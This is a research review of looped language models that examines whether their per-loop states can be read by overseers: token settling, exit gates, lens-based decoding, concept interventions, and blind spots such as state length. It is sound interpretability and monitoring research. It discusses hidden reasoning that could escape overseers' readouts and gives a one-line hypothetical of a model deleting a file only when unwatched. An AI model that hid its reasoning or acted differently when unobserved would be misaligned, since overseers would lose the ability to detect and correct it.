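Olszowiec and colleagues measured when tokens settle in eight looped models from four families. The models answered up to 300 prompts from each of four sets: MATH competition problems, GSM8K word problems, short arithmetic questions, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. They always wrote their most probable token. The researchers then took a readout after every loop at every position. If $a_t$ is the most probable token after loop $t$, and $T$ is the last loop, the decision loop of a token is

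$$t_{\mathrm{dec}}=\min\{t : a_{t'}=a_T \text{ for every } t' \text{ from } t \text{ to } T\},$$

the first loop from which the top token no longer changes. If the readouts over six loops are 8, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, the decision loop is 3, even though the first loop already gave the final token.

The table shows the results for generated tokens. Ranges cover the four prompt sets.

| Model | Loops run | Settled at loop 1 | Loop by which 90% have settled | Share of probability change after the decision |
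|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 70–85% | 2–5 | 77% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 61–83% | 2–4 | 73% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 83–92% | 1–2 | 82% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 73–90% | 2–3 | 80% |
| Parcae-1.3B | 8 | 85–90% | 2–3 | 86% |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 83–93% | 1–2 | 88% |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 20 | 29–36% | 2 | 35% |
| Huginn | 16 | 28–42% | 8–11 | 46% |

On average across the four sets, six of the eight models had settled 76% to 89% of their tokens by loop 1. LoopUS had settled only 33% by loop 1, but 96% by loop 2. Huginn also started at 33% and was the only model to settle gradually.

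Huginn seems slow partly because we are counting loops, and its loops have fewer layers. One loop of Ouro-1.4B is 24 layers, whereas Huginn has applied only 8 layers after its first loop, including the four outside the core block. Huginn settles 90% by loops 8 to 11, after 36 to 48 layers, while Ouro-1.4B needs 48 to 120 layers to settle the same 90%. Depth doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because Rec-OLMo has already settled most of its tokens after its first loop, which is just 14 layers in.

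The last column of the table covers what the loops do after the decision. Olszowiec and colleagues added up the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between successive readouts. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, about three quarters or more of the total came after the top token had stopped changing, and that token's lead over the runner-up kept growing.

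Luo and Yu worked out when an answer survives such changes. Suppose answer $a$ leads a competitor $b$ by a score gap $g_b$, and $b$ gains $u_b$ on $a$ over the remaining loops. Then $a$ finishes on top exactly when

$$u_b<g_b\quad\text{for every competitor } b.$$

Loops can therefore raise all the scores together, or lift a candidate that is far behind, without affecting the outcome.

They also tested whether the updates favour the answer that is already ahead. For multiple-choice questions, they took the actual changes in the four options' scores and reassigned them among the options in all 24 possible orders. Huginn's real updates preserved the current answer less often than the shuffled ones did, at 78% against 82% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 70% against 77% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. For Ouro-1.4B they found no clear difference. So Huginn's loops do more than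 reinforce the leading answer. However, regression to the mean could also produce this result, since an answer that leads partly because of noise tends to lose ground later.

### All tokens against one answer token

Early settling can be consistent with the Quora experiment because the two studies measured different outputs. Zhu and colleagues looked at one forced label per pair, often on a close call, whereas Olszowiec and colleagues counted every token of a free answer, including function words, punctuation and numbers copied from the question. If a 100-token answer contains one such label, that label could change at every loop while the other 99 tokens settle at loop 1, and the model would still score 99%.

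Free generation also favours early settling because the text consists of the model's own most probable tokens. In the prompt, which someone else wrote, the Ouro models had settled only 63% to 66% of tokens at loop 1. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports a similar pattern for encyclopaedia text, where readouts at the end of Ouro's earlier loops match the final token 60% to 92% of the time.

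The number of loops does not explain the conflict. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, two more than it was trained with. On a given text, extra loops can move the decision loop later but never earlier, because they give the top token more chances to change. With four loops, the share settled at loop 1 would be the same or higher.

Huginn shows the same contrast between text and labels. Luo and Yu scored its answers by their labels on 128 MMLU questions. The label after loop 8 differed from the label after loop 32 on 56 questions, and the label after loop 16 differed from it on 20. The labels after loops 8 and 16 must therefore have differed from each other on at least 36 questions (28%), when nearly all of Huginn's free text had already settled.

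The tokens that settle late may matter far more than their number suggests. Merin collects scores for Ouro on GSM8K when it writes out its reasoning: about 43% with one loop, and 75% to 77% with two to four. At loop 1, Ouro-1.4B had settled 85% of its tokens on this set, so in a solution of 200 tokens about 30 would have come out differently. Many of those differences must be harmless changes of wording, or the model could not solve 43% of the problems with one loop. The rest cost it more than 30 points. (The comparison is rough, because a model that runs only one loop also leaves different vectors in the KV cache for later tokens to read.)

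Most of this improvement comes with the second loop. On MMLU, Ouro scores 41.2% at loop 1, 60.4% at loop 2 and 67.5% at loop 4. Merin cautions that part of the jump from loop 1 to loop 2 may just reflect a weak readout at loop 1. Still, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* finds a similar pattern in Ouro's early layers, where information about whether an answer will be correct becomes readable mostly with the second loop.

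Some answers take longer to settle. For the sum 47 + 38, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that "eighty" is visible at the end of loop 2, but the answer does not settle in the middle layers until loop 4. This is a single example, but an average over all tokens would not reveal similar cases, even if there were many.

### Whether later loops make the answer better

Even a readout that changes at every loop need not be getting closer to the truth. Luo and Yu therefore separate agreement with the final answer from correctness. Of $N$ questions, let $N_{wr}$ be those on which the answer goes from wrong to right between loop $t$ and the last loop, $N_{rw}$ those on which it goes from right to wrong, and $N_{ww}$ those on which it goes from one wrong answer to another. Then

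$$\text{share of answers changed}=\frac{N_{wr}+N_{rw}+N_{ww}}{N},\qquad \text{gain in accuracy}=\frac{N_{wr}-N_{rw}}{N}.$$

Between loops 4 and 32, Huginn changed its answers to 61 of 128 MMLU questions. It corrected 24 wrong answers, changed 7 right answers to wrong ones, and replaced 30 wrong answers with different wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 13 points, although fewer than half of the changes were corrections. On ARC-Challenge, it changed 101 answers over the same loops and finished with four fewer right. Its final score there was 27 out of 128, below the 32 expected from guessing among four options, so reading those changes as a line of reasoning would be interpreting noise.

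Olszowiec and colleagues measured accuracy at each loop on prompt tokens, where the true next token is known. They counted how many wrong first predictions the loops corrected and how many right ones they made wrong. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is perfect. The table averages over the four prompt sets and HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages.

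| Model | Accuracy at loop 1 | At the best loop | At the last loop | Fixed | Broken | Calibration error, first and last loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 53.4% | 60.5% | 58.0% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 0.181, 0.087 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 48.4% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 0.132, 0.181 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 56.1% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 0.164, 0.080 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 47.6% | 48.6% | 45.2% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 0.136, 0.213 |
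| Huginn | 45.4% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 19.1% | 2.5% | 0.117, 0.079 |

The base Ouro models read prompts best at loop 4 in nine of ten combinations of model and prompt set, and at loop 3 in the other. Huginn improves until about loop 8 to 10 and stays level after that. The Thinking models are best at loop 1 or 2 in seven of ten combinations, and by the last loop they are less accurate and more overconfident.

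That decline is weaker evidence against the later loops than it seems. In the remaining three combinations, the Thinking models were best at loop 4 or 5. The table goes up to loop 6, but the models were trained with four loops, so some of the decline may come from running more loops than in training. Predicting the next word of a question is also a different skill from solving it. Zhu and colleagues found that the smaller Thinking model could solve almost no OlympiadBench problems with one loop, so its later loops clearly help when it writes an answer, even if they hurt its predictions when it reads a question.

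In *Think-at-Hard*, Fu, You and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of damage in reasoning text. They fine-tuned the ordinary model Qwen3-1.7B to run two loops in the style of Ouro. The second loop corrected 8.7% of next-token predictions but changed 2.1% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 73.1% to 79.7%. They call these new errors "latent overthinking". Running the second loop only where the first prediction was wrong would avoid all of them and raise accuracy to 81.8%.

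The true next token is unknown during generation, so when testing on whole problems, Fu and colleagues used the predictions of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, to choose where to loop. The score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, rose from 40.6% to 47.9%. Some of that gain may come from using the larger model's predictions to locate errors. Their own model is a more practical test because a small trained network selects which tokens get a second loop. The model skips the second loop on 93% of tokens and beats models that always loop by 3.8% to 4.4%, although it also uses a different attention mechanism.

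The readouts that a model later abandons contain some information. Olszowiec and colleagues found that for 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier loop predicted the right token and the last loop did not. But a majority vote over the loops never beat the best single loop, so picking out the correct readouts would take a better method than voting.

### Harder problems and exit gates

Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no sign that harder problems need more loops, even though one would expect this if looping were a form of deliberation. In every model, the number of times the top token changed varied by less than 0.08 per token from the easiest MATH problems to the hardest. The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the operands grew from one digit to three. But these averages are diluted, as before, because a solution to a hard problem contains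 many easy words. The difficulty may affect only a few tokens or simply make the solution longer.

Small looped models that answer with a single token can take more loops to settle on an answer when the problem is harder. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained four-layer models to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23, using up to six loops. When the training loss gave each loop's error a fixed weight, the models stayed uncertain for more loops on expressions with more operations.

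Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, tested a looped model of 30 million parameters on questions that required chaining up to ten facts from a set of 2,000 invented ones. The median loop at which the correct answer first scored highest rose from 1 to 4 as the chains got longer. The gap between the top two scores typically changed abruptly, by about 6 to 8 logits (raw scores before softmax) in that one loop, and the correct answer nearly always kept the highest score afterwards.

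Although the answer appeared abruptly in the readouts, the model must have been combining facts during the earlier loops. The readouts never showed the intermediate facts. After the answer appeared, the hidden state kept moving, mostly by growing longer in a way that does not affect the output. Something similar might explain why Ouro-1.4B settles most of its tokens at loop 1 while the state of most tokens keeps taking large steps to the end, but Lam-Muir did not test Ouro. The evidence for abruptness is limited to two training runs with the same seed, and the strictest comparison has only 71 control steps. Lam-Muir also withdrew a claim that the state slows down when the model commits to an answer, because further checks showed that the result depended on how movement is measured.

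Exit gates might measure effort more directly. If a gate stopped the loop as soon as the model had its answer, an overseer could use the loop count to see which tokens had taken work. Ouro's gate looks poor at this in the figures from Olszowiec and colleagues, firing on average 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the decision loop. LoopUS's gate fires 16.6 loops after it.

For Ouro, these delays depend heavily on how firing is defined. Olszowiec and colleagues count a gate as fired once its output stays above 0.5, while Ouro's own rule adds up the probability of exiting at each loop and stops when the total passes a threshold. A gate that outputs 0.4 at every loop never fires under the first rule, but under Ouro's rule it passes a threshold of 0.5 at loop 2, since $0.4+0.6\times0.4=0.64$. Ouro's average firing times, between loops 4.7 and 5.9, are also beyond the four loops used in its training.

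Popescu and colleagues applied the cumulative rule to six multiple-choice benchmarks, with thresholds tuned on separate data. The gates of the two base Ouro models stopped after 2.5 to 3.9 loops on average. Simple rules did about as well, such as stopping when the top probability is high enough or when the hidden state has nearly stopped changing direction. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and used fewer loops in seven, though many of the differences were small.

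Results from the small arithmetic models suggest why a trained gate has so little advantage. During training, the gate's exit probabilities also weight the prediction error at each loop, so the gate influences which loops are trained to give good answers. Popescu and colleagues compared this with fixed weights. When every input got the same number of loops, putting more of the fixed weight on early loops reduced the number needed for 95% accuracy from 4.5 to 2.5. Fitting a new gate to a model already trained with one did not help.

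The loop at which an answer settles depends partly on the training objective, not only on how much computation the problem needs. Ouro's training penalises prediction errors at every loop, which strongly favours predicting the right token in the first loop. This cannot be the only cause of early settling, because Parcae and Rec-OLMo settle just as early after training with random loop counts.

### What early settling means for the dispute

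Early settling weakens the case that Ouro's readouts are a useful reasoning trace. For about four in five of the tokens Ouro-1.4B writes, the most likely token is the same after every loop, and only the probabilities change. Most of Ouro's tokens would also count as rationalised after an early decision by the proxy that Zhu and colleagues applied to Qwen.

The same figures are somewhat reassuring for people who worry about hidden reasoning. For most tokens, the later loops do not appear to compare alternatives for the next word. The hidden reasoning that does change the output is concentrated in a minority of tokens. An overseer with access to each loop's readout can find these tokens by checking where the readouts differ.

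But a loop can be useful even when it doesn't change the token predicted at its own position, because later tokens read its keys and values from the KV cache. In Zhu and colleagues' cache experiment, Ouro did far worse when later tokens could read only the first loop's cache than when they could read only the last loop's, which suggests that this contribution matters. Both restrictions made the model read vectors from loops it did not normally read them from, so unfamiliar input alone is unlikely to explain why it did so much worse with the first loop's cache.

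Results on early exit do not remove this worry. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) points out that Ouro's released code runs every loop anyway, so its quality scores are measured with the deeper loops' keys and values still in the cache. Olszowiec and colleagues also ran all the loops. A token that looks finished at loop 1 may therefore still affect what the model writes several words later. One could test this by replacing the later loops' cache entries with first-loop entries only at positions where the top token had already settled, and measuring how far the score falls.

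## Whether loop states can be read as words

A looped model turns its last loop state into a token, so that state has to be in a form its output head can use. If the model is also trained to predict well after earlier loops, those states must be usable too, and an observer can decode them to see what the model would have written at each point. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) calls looped models "uniquely transparent" for this reason. It studied Huginn, but *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already decoded states from the same model and found little sign of readable reasoning.

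Most of this conflict goes away if we separate the answer the model currently favours from the steps it takes to get there. Readouts of loop states often show the answer. There is much less evidence that they show the steps, and the best evidence comes from the middle of a loop, where the output head alone decodes very little.

### Why training matters

Reading a loop state takes no approximation of the kind that the logit lens needs, Olszowiec and colleagues argue, because every loop ends at the same place in the network as the last one. Ending at the same place is not enough, though. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, trained looped models of 44 and 129 million parameters with four loops each. For some they computed the prediction error after every loop, and for others only after the fourth. The models had the same kind of shared block and output head, but those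 with an error signal only at the end made poor predictions after a single loop. So the argument for readability depends on the training scheme:

| Error signal in training | Examples | Must an early loop state yield a good prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| After every loop | Ouro | Yes, through the output head |
| After the last loop, with a random number of loops | Huginn, Parcae, Rec-OLMo | Yes, at loop counts that training often draws, but through the coda |
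| After the last loop, with a fixed number of loops | Sharma and Vu's comparison models | No |

The coda affects what a readout means. *Right Direction, Wrong Step* (2026) notes that Ouro's loop state goes straight into a linear output head, while Huginn's first passes through the non-linear coda, whose two layers can do some computation. Cui and Ye say that each of Huginn's states is ready to decode "not approximately, but exactly". This is true of the prediction Huginn would make if it stopped looping at that state, but the state itself may not resemble a word before the coda processes it.

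The argument also covers only the next token. Suppose a model must answer 2 × 3 + 1 with a single digit. The correct next token is "7" after every loop, so training never rewards a loop for producing the intermediate result "6". If loop 2's readout gives "6" a probability of 0.9 and "7" a probability of 0.05, the error at that loop is $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$. A vaguer readout that gives "7" a probability of 0.3 has an error of $-\ln 0.3\approx 1.2$. Training every loop to predict the next token therefore discourages a loop from ending with an intermediate result as its top prediction. The intermediate result could still appear lower in the list of likely tokens, or in the middle of the block, where training doesn't compute an error directly.

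### A two-step sum

Lu and colleagues looked for this kind of intermediate result. They gave Huginn sums with three one-digit numbers, such as 2 × 3 + 1, and told it to answer immediately. After each of 16 loops, they ranked all tokens by their score in the readout, with the most likely token at rank 1. If Huginn solved the sum in steps, "6" should reach rank 1 first and "7" should overtake it later. If it went straight to the answer, "7" should lead from early on. This table uses invented ranks to show the difference.

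| Loop | Step by step: rank of "6" | Step by step: rank of "7" | Straight to the answer: rank of "6" | Straight to the answer: rank of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 900 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 1 | 50 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The findings resembled the second pattern. Lu and colleagues averaged over 67 sums that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both results rose quickly in rank in the first few loops, and the final one generally ranked higher. Around loop 6, the order reversed in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Huginn may be re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result.

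The experiment could easily have missed a chain of steps. Huginn got only 19% of the full set of 2,000 sums right, so some of the 67 may have been correct by chance. The comparison token was "the", so both "6" and "7" would outrank it as soon as Huginn started to predict a number, even if it had calculated neither. An unrelated digit would have been a better control. Huginn may also have few unwritten chains to find, because it solves few multi-step problems without written reasoning. On GSM8K, going from 4 to 32 loops raised its accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%, while written reasoning raised it to 25% or 38%, depending on how strict the marking was.

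The decoded tokens also depended heavily on the choice of layer and decoder. Lu and colleagues decoded the state after each of the four layers in Huginn's loop in two ways, with the output head alone (the logit lens) and with the coda followed by the output head (the coda lens). After the fourth layer, the logit lens produced words like "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens produced mostly digits, and the coda lens produced words like "answer" and "clarification".

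The fourth layer's result fits the argument from training, because the coda always receives that layer's output and the output head never receives it directly. Training does not explain why the head can decode the first three layers. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) cites these results to warn that what one can read from a state depends partly on the tool used to read it.

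### What readable steps look like in Coconut and CODI

Intermediate results are much easier to find in a different kind of latent reasoning. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI, which both feed hidden states back in as inputs and used six latent steps before answering. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When they applied the output head to Coconut's latent steps, the top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two partial results and the answer.

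To check this at scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten most likely tokens at each latent step and searched backwards from the answer for a complete correct solution in which every number appears before the result it contributes to. They found one for 65% to 93% of the school mathematics problems that the models answered correctly. In an earlier workshop version, which used only models built on GPT-2 Small, they found the correct solution for 24% to 36% of wrong answers and 71% to 93% of right ones. Some matches may be coincidences, since each step has ten candidates and many problems have several acceptable solutions, but coincidence alone would not obviously produce such a large gap.

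A readable trace does little to explain an answer if the model doesn't need the trace to reach it, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cut the latent reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it on the same puzzles. On school mathematics, cutting the latent steps did change the answers.

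Even there, the steps may not have improved accuracy. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, with latent steps or with written steps, so that all three modes had the same training data. On school mathematics, one of four models was 5.9 percentage points more accurate with latent steps than when answering directly. In the other three, the difference ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.4. So a model can depend on its latent steps when it uses them, yet do about as well when it answers directly.

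These findings do not carry over to Ouro or Huginn. Coconut and CODI learn from worked solutions. Coconut replaces written steps with latent ones during training, and CODI is trained to match its hidden states to those of a model that writes its steps, so we would expect their latent steps to resemble written ones. Ouro and Huginn instead learn to predict the same next token after each loop. Coconut also has a separate position for each latent step, and later steps can look back at it through attention. In a looped model, all the loop states at a position are used to predict the same next token, so any partial result has to be held in the same state as everything else. This comparison suggests training a looped model with partial results as the targets of its early loops, then checking whether those results become readable and whether accuracy suffers.

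### Changing answers in Huginn

Cui and Ye read Huginn's state by applying the coda after each of 30 loops, a method that suits the model's training. They tracked the probability of each answer option on 260 four-option multiple-choice questions, and repeated every question with 25 orderings of the options to average out any preference for a position.

In one example, Huginn is told that starfish are not fish and asked what they are. Its leading answer is first "fish" and then "echinoderm". Cui and Ye count a switch as backtracking if one option leads for at least three loops in a row and a different one later leads for at least three and finishes first. This happened on 32% of questions with plausible wrong options. Huginn's predictions also kept changing for 54% more loops on those questions than on versions with absurd wrong options. When Cui and Ye removed the correct option, Huginn's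 predictions stayed uncertain to the end.

These readouts do show something about the model's processing, since the option that Huginn abandoned was usually (72% of the time) the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25%, but their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so chance is a third. That total also means that either Huginn never abandoned a correct answer, which would be surprising given the right-to-wrong changes that Luo and Yu found in the same model, or the table leaves those cases out. Which of these is true matters for the claim that backtracking helps. Accuracy was 34% higher on questions with backtracking than on the rest, but the two groups contain different questions, and only 52% of the reversals ended on the correct answer.

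Cui and Ye observed a sequence of favoured answers. Huginn may have moved from "fish" to "echinoderm" because it took account of the word "aren't", or because more loops strengthened a memorised association between starfish and echinoderms. The four probabilities would look the same either way, so Cui and Ye's results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues. In both studies, the coda turned Huginn's states at the end of a loop into sensible candidate answers, but neither team observed the steps that led to those answers.

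### Inside the loop

The best evidence for readable steps comes from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, which compares Ouro-2.6B and Huginn with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model. On eight chat prompts, Wang and Reid first applied the output head directly to states throughout each network and counted how often the top token was the one the model went on to write.

| Model and place | Top token matches the written one |
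|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, at the ends of loops | 64–71% |
| Ouro-2.6B, inside loops | 1–7% |
| Huginn, anywhere in the loop after the first few passes | 15–25% |
| Huginn, after the coda | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, layers 8 to 40 | at most 9% |

Ouro is therefore highly readable at four points and hardly readable in the 47 layers before each of them. Huginn is weakly readable everywhere, which Wang and Reid attribute to its random loop counts in training. They found that direct decoding of Huginn's chat replies worked best after the fourth layer of each loop, but Lu and colleagues got nonsense from that layer on arithmetic. The tasks and measures differ, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

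To read the middle of a loop, Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic had introduced for ordinary transformers. For a state $h_v$ at layer $v$ and a later state $h_t$, the lens is the matrix

$$J_v=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right],$$

which describes how small changes at layer $v$ alter the later state, averaged over many texts (here 1,000 passages from Wikipedia). Multiplying the middle state by this matrix gives a rough translation into the later state's terms, which the output head can then decode. Unlike a linear probe, the lens needs no labelled examples of what to look for.

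With this lens, Wang and Reid could read an intermediate step in Ouro's states. They gave Ouro the sentence "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle of loop 1, the lens produced words like "boots" and "footwear". From loop 2 onwards, it produced "Italy", which is not in the prompt and which Ouro needs for the answer but does not have to write.

A longer version of the riddle asked for the currency before 2002. Wang and Reid counted how often each word appeared among the main components of Ouro's states. "Italy" appeared 177 times in the first loop and 390 times in the last, while "euro" peaked at 259 in loop 2 and fell to 188. Ouro gave the correct answer, the Italian lira. Huginn answered "the Euro", and words for Italy or its currency appeared only 5 times in its whole computation. Someone who saw these counts could make a good guess at why Huginn failed.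 But these are only a few prompts, and the researchers knew the answer when they chose which words to track.

### Where the Jacobian lens fails

A lens fitted from an early loop of Ouro to its final state produced mostly punctuation. The lens fails at the boundary between loops. "Italy" is present in the middle of loop 2 and again in the middle of loop 3, but a lens from one to the other lost it. The component for "Italy" had only about a tenth of its proper strength, although the state as a whole kept 27% to 46% of its size. In Qwen, the same concept was preserved across 39 layers.

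Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires every loop to end in a state that predicts the next token. Each loop therefore converts its intermediate content into that form, and the next loop has to convert it back. They describe the content as destroyed and re-derived, but "destroyed" is too strong. In a carry loop like Ouro's, the states at the end of loop 2, taken across all positions, must still contain whatever loop 3 uses to arrive at Italy. A linear translation from one loop to the next fails, but an observer can get around this by fitting a separate lens to the end of each loop, as Wang and Reid did.

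In Huginn, the lens worked over only about two loops, whichever loop it started from, so Wang and Reid placed a target at the end of every loop to cover the whole computation. Using the same weights in every loop made this easier. Lenses fitted separately for loops 8 and 12 were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991, where 1 means the same direction), so a lens fitted to one loop should work for the others. In Ouro, the average similarity between loops was lower, at 0.885, but still high.

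The lens also misses anything the model is storing but not currently using. Its matrix measures how the state affects later states, so it leaves out information that has no effect yet. Wang and Reid gave the models lists of words to remember and counted how many they could decode from the models' states. The lens found 2.4 words in Ouro and 0.7 in the much larger Qwen, and another way of decoding the same states roughly doubled or tripled these numbers. They conclude that the counts reflect the decoding method and not the models' memory. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) explains this bias more generally. The lens favours "coherent features", which are roughly directions along which the network consistently amplifies small changes, and a plan that a model is storing for later might not be among them.

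### Whether the decoded words affect the answer

Merin's test with capital cities showed that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from its state. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about a recurrent puzzle solver that is not a language model. Probes could read a puzzle's constraints from the solver's state with about 90% accuracy, but this doesn't establish that the solver uses them.

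Wang and Reid intervened on the models to test whether they use the concepts that the decoded words name, which Zhu and colleagues had not done for Ouro. They used questions whose answer depends on an intermediate concept, such as a country, and replaced the direction for that concept with the direction for another. If the model uses the concept, its answer should change to fit the new one. When they did this in loops 2 to 4 of Ouro, the answer changed as predicted in 73 of 192 trials (38%), about the same as in Qwen (42%). In Huginn it changed in 13% of trials, though Huginn answered fewer than half of the questions correctly even without the intervention.

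This is the clearest evidence so far that readable content in a looped model helps to cause its answer. But the success rate varied greatly with the type of concept. In Ouro it was 33 of 48 for countries, 24 for animals, 16 for months and 0 for numbers. Merin's attempt to change an unwritten sum in Ouro was inconclusive. For arithmetic, where readable steps would be easiest to check, there is still no good evidence that the model calculates with the numbers that can be read from it.

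The same experiment shows that a readout can miss information that later loops use. When Wang and Reid changed the concept only in loop 2, the success rate fell to 21%. In the failed trials, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of loop 2, then dropped to 44th by loop 4 while the original answer returned to the top. The later loops reconstructed the original concept from information that the replacement had not removed.

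Deleting the concept's direction in loop 2 had no effect on any of 42 correct answers, for a similar reason. But when they deleted the ten word directions that best described each state, only 6 of the 42 answers survived. Deleting ten random word directions left 37 intact. Any one decoded word may therefore capture only a small part of what the next loop uses. Even 50 word directions accounted for just 21.5% of the variance in Ouro's states, 10.2% in Huginn's and 4.3% in Qwen's. (The rest need not be important, since variance measures size and not influence.)

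### The blind spot in the readout

Sharma and Vu found that a readout can't show a state's length in most models, because they normalise the state (rescale it to a standard length) before passing it to the output head. If the state is $H=su$, where $s$ is its length and $u$ its direction, the output head receives only $u$, so states with the same direction and different lengths have identical readouts. That loop's prediction error doesn't change with $s$ either, so training can't use it to correct the length.

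The length can still affect the next loop. In a common design, the block adds an update $b(u)$ to the old state:

$$F(su)=su+b(u).$$

For large $s$, this turns the direction by about $b_\perp(u)/s$, where $b_\perp$ is the part of the update perpendicular to $u$. If two states have the same direction but lengths of 100 and 10,000, an observer would see the same words in both, but the next loop would turn the shorter one about a hundred times as far.

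This happened in Sharma and Vu's small models. With an error signal after every loop and normalisation before the output head, the average state length reached about 39,000 in the smaller model and 56,000 in the larger. Without normalisation, it was 44 and 77. The very long states hardly changed direction, so the later loops stopped contributing. The smaller model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four. Without normalisation, it improved from 5.14 to 4.94.

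The output head's insensitivity to the state's length is probably harmless for anyone trying to read a model. When Sharma and Vu rescaled the states to remove the growth in length, the models' predictions barely changed, so the extra length was not storing anything useful. Ouro also normalises its state between loops, which prevents the length from building up. Sharma and Vu confirmed that multiplying the final state of Ouro-1.4B by anything from 0.1 to 10 leaves its prediction error almost unchanged, but this concerns only the readout, not the next loop. More generally, training every loop to predict well controls only what the output head can detect.

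Ouro's output head produces many more token scores than the state has numbers, so someone with all 49,152 probabilities could in principle work backwards to nearly the whole state, barring special cases and rounding errors. But people read only the top few tokens. Whatever else the next loop uses is spread over tiny differences among thousands of unlikely words, which nobody can read as language.

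Huginn also receives the encoded prompt again at every loop, so its loop state does not contain everything that influences the output. Wang and Reid replaced this encoding partway through with that of a prompt that differed in one word. The final output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations they tried, even when they made the change at loop 12 of 16. In normal use the prompt stays the same, so this does not hide anything from an observer. But it does mean that Huginn keeps recomputing any readable answer in its state from the prompt, rather than storing it as a conclusion.

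### Whether the model can describe its own loop states

If the output head and the lenses give an incomplete picture, the model might still be able to put its loop states into words itself. *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) tests whether looping brings Ouro's written judgements closer to what its hidden states contain. The researchers prompted Ouro to judge whether given answers were safe or given mathematical solutions were correct, and trained linear probes to make the same judgements from its hidden states. With more loops, Ouro's written judgements improved and the gap to the probes narrowed, but partly because the probes got worse. The experiment used up to eight loops, twice as many as in Ouro's training, which may explain some of the probes' decline.

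They also added a concept to Ouro's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed a foreign thought and what the thought was about. Ouro identified the concept mainly when they added it in the last loop. Wang and Reid's results suggest this is because later loops tend to undo a change made in only one earlier loop. When they added concepts with their own method, Ouro-2.6B named the right one in 31% of cases. Huginn named none of 97 concepts correctly, and Qwen also failed. Ouro's ability may come from its training signal at every loop, but the three models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

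### One list of words per position

Even a perfect readout would give only a list of tokens with their probabilities for each position and loop. Written reasoning can state that the country must be Italy because it is shaped like a boot, so the question concerns the lira. The readouts contain "boots", "Italy" and "lira", but the reader has to supply the connections between them. That is easy for a riddle with a known solution. It would be much harder for a condition such as "delete the file only if nobody is watching", because a list of likely words can't express the "only if". The same words could also appear if the model had considered the idea and rejected it.

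## The argument from greater expressive capacity

The commenter in the Astra discussion argued that, for a given set of training data, a looped model can learn to do certain operations implicitly that an ordinary one of the same depth can't, which makes it harder to monitor. The argument needs three premises:

1. At equal unrolled depth, a looped model can learn to carry out some operations in its hidden states that an ordinary model can't.
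2. These operations leave nothing for an overseer to read.
3. The looped model will use them for reasoning that an overseer cares about and that an ordinary model would have had to write down.

The comment doesn't state premise 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

If expressive capacity means what a network could compute with the best possible weights, premise 1 is false, as we will see. But the comment mentions training data, so its claim seems to be about the weights that training produces. That claim has better support, although the evidence comes from small models and varies a lot between tasks.

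### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

Suppose someone shuffles five cups 64 times and a model has to say where each cup ends up. A person would follow the cups one shuffle at a time. A transformer processes all 64 shuffles at once, but positions can't use each other's results from the same layer, so any result that depends on an earlier one must be computed in a later layer. The model can save layers by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. This takes $\log_2 64=6$ rounds, and 1,024 shuffles would take ten.

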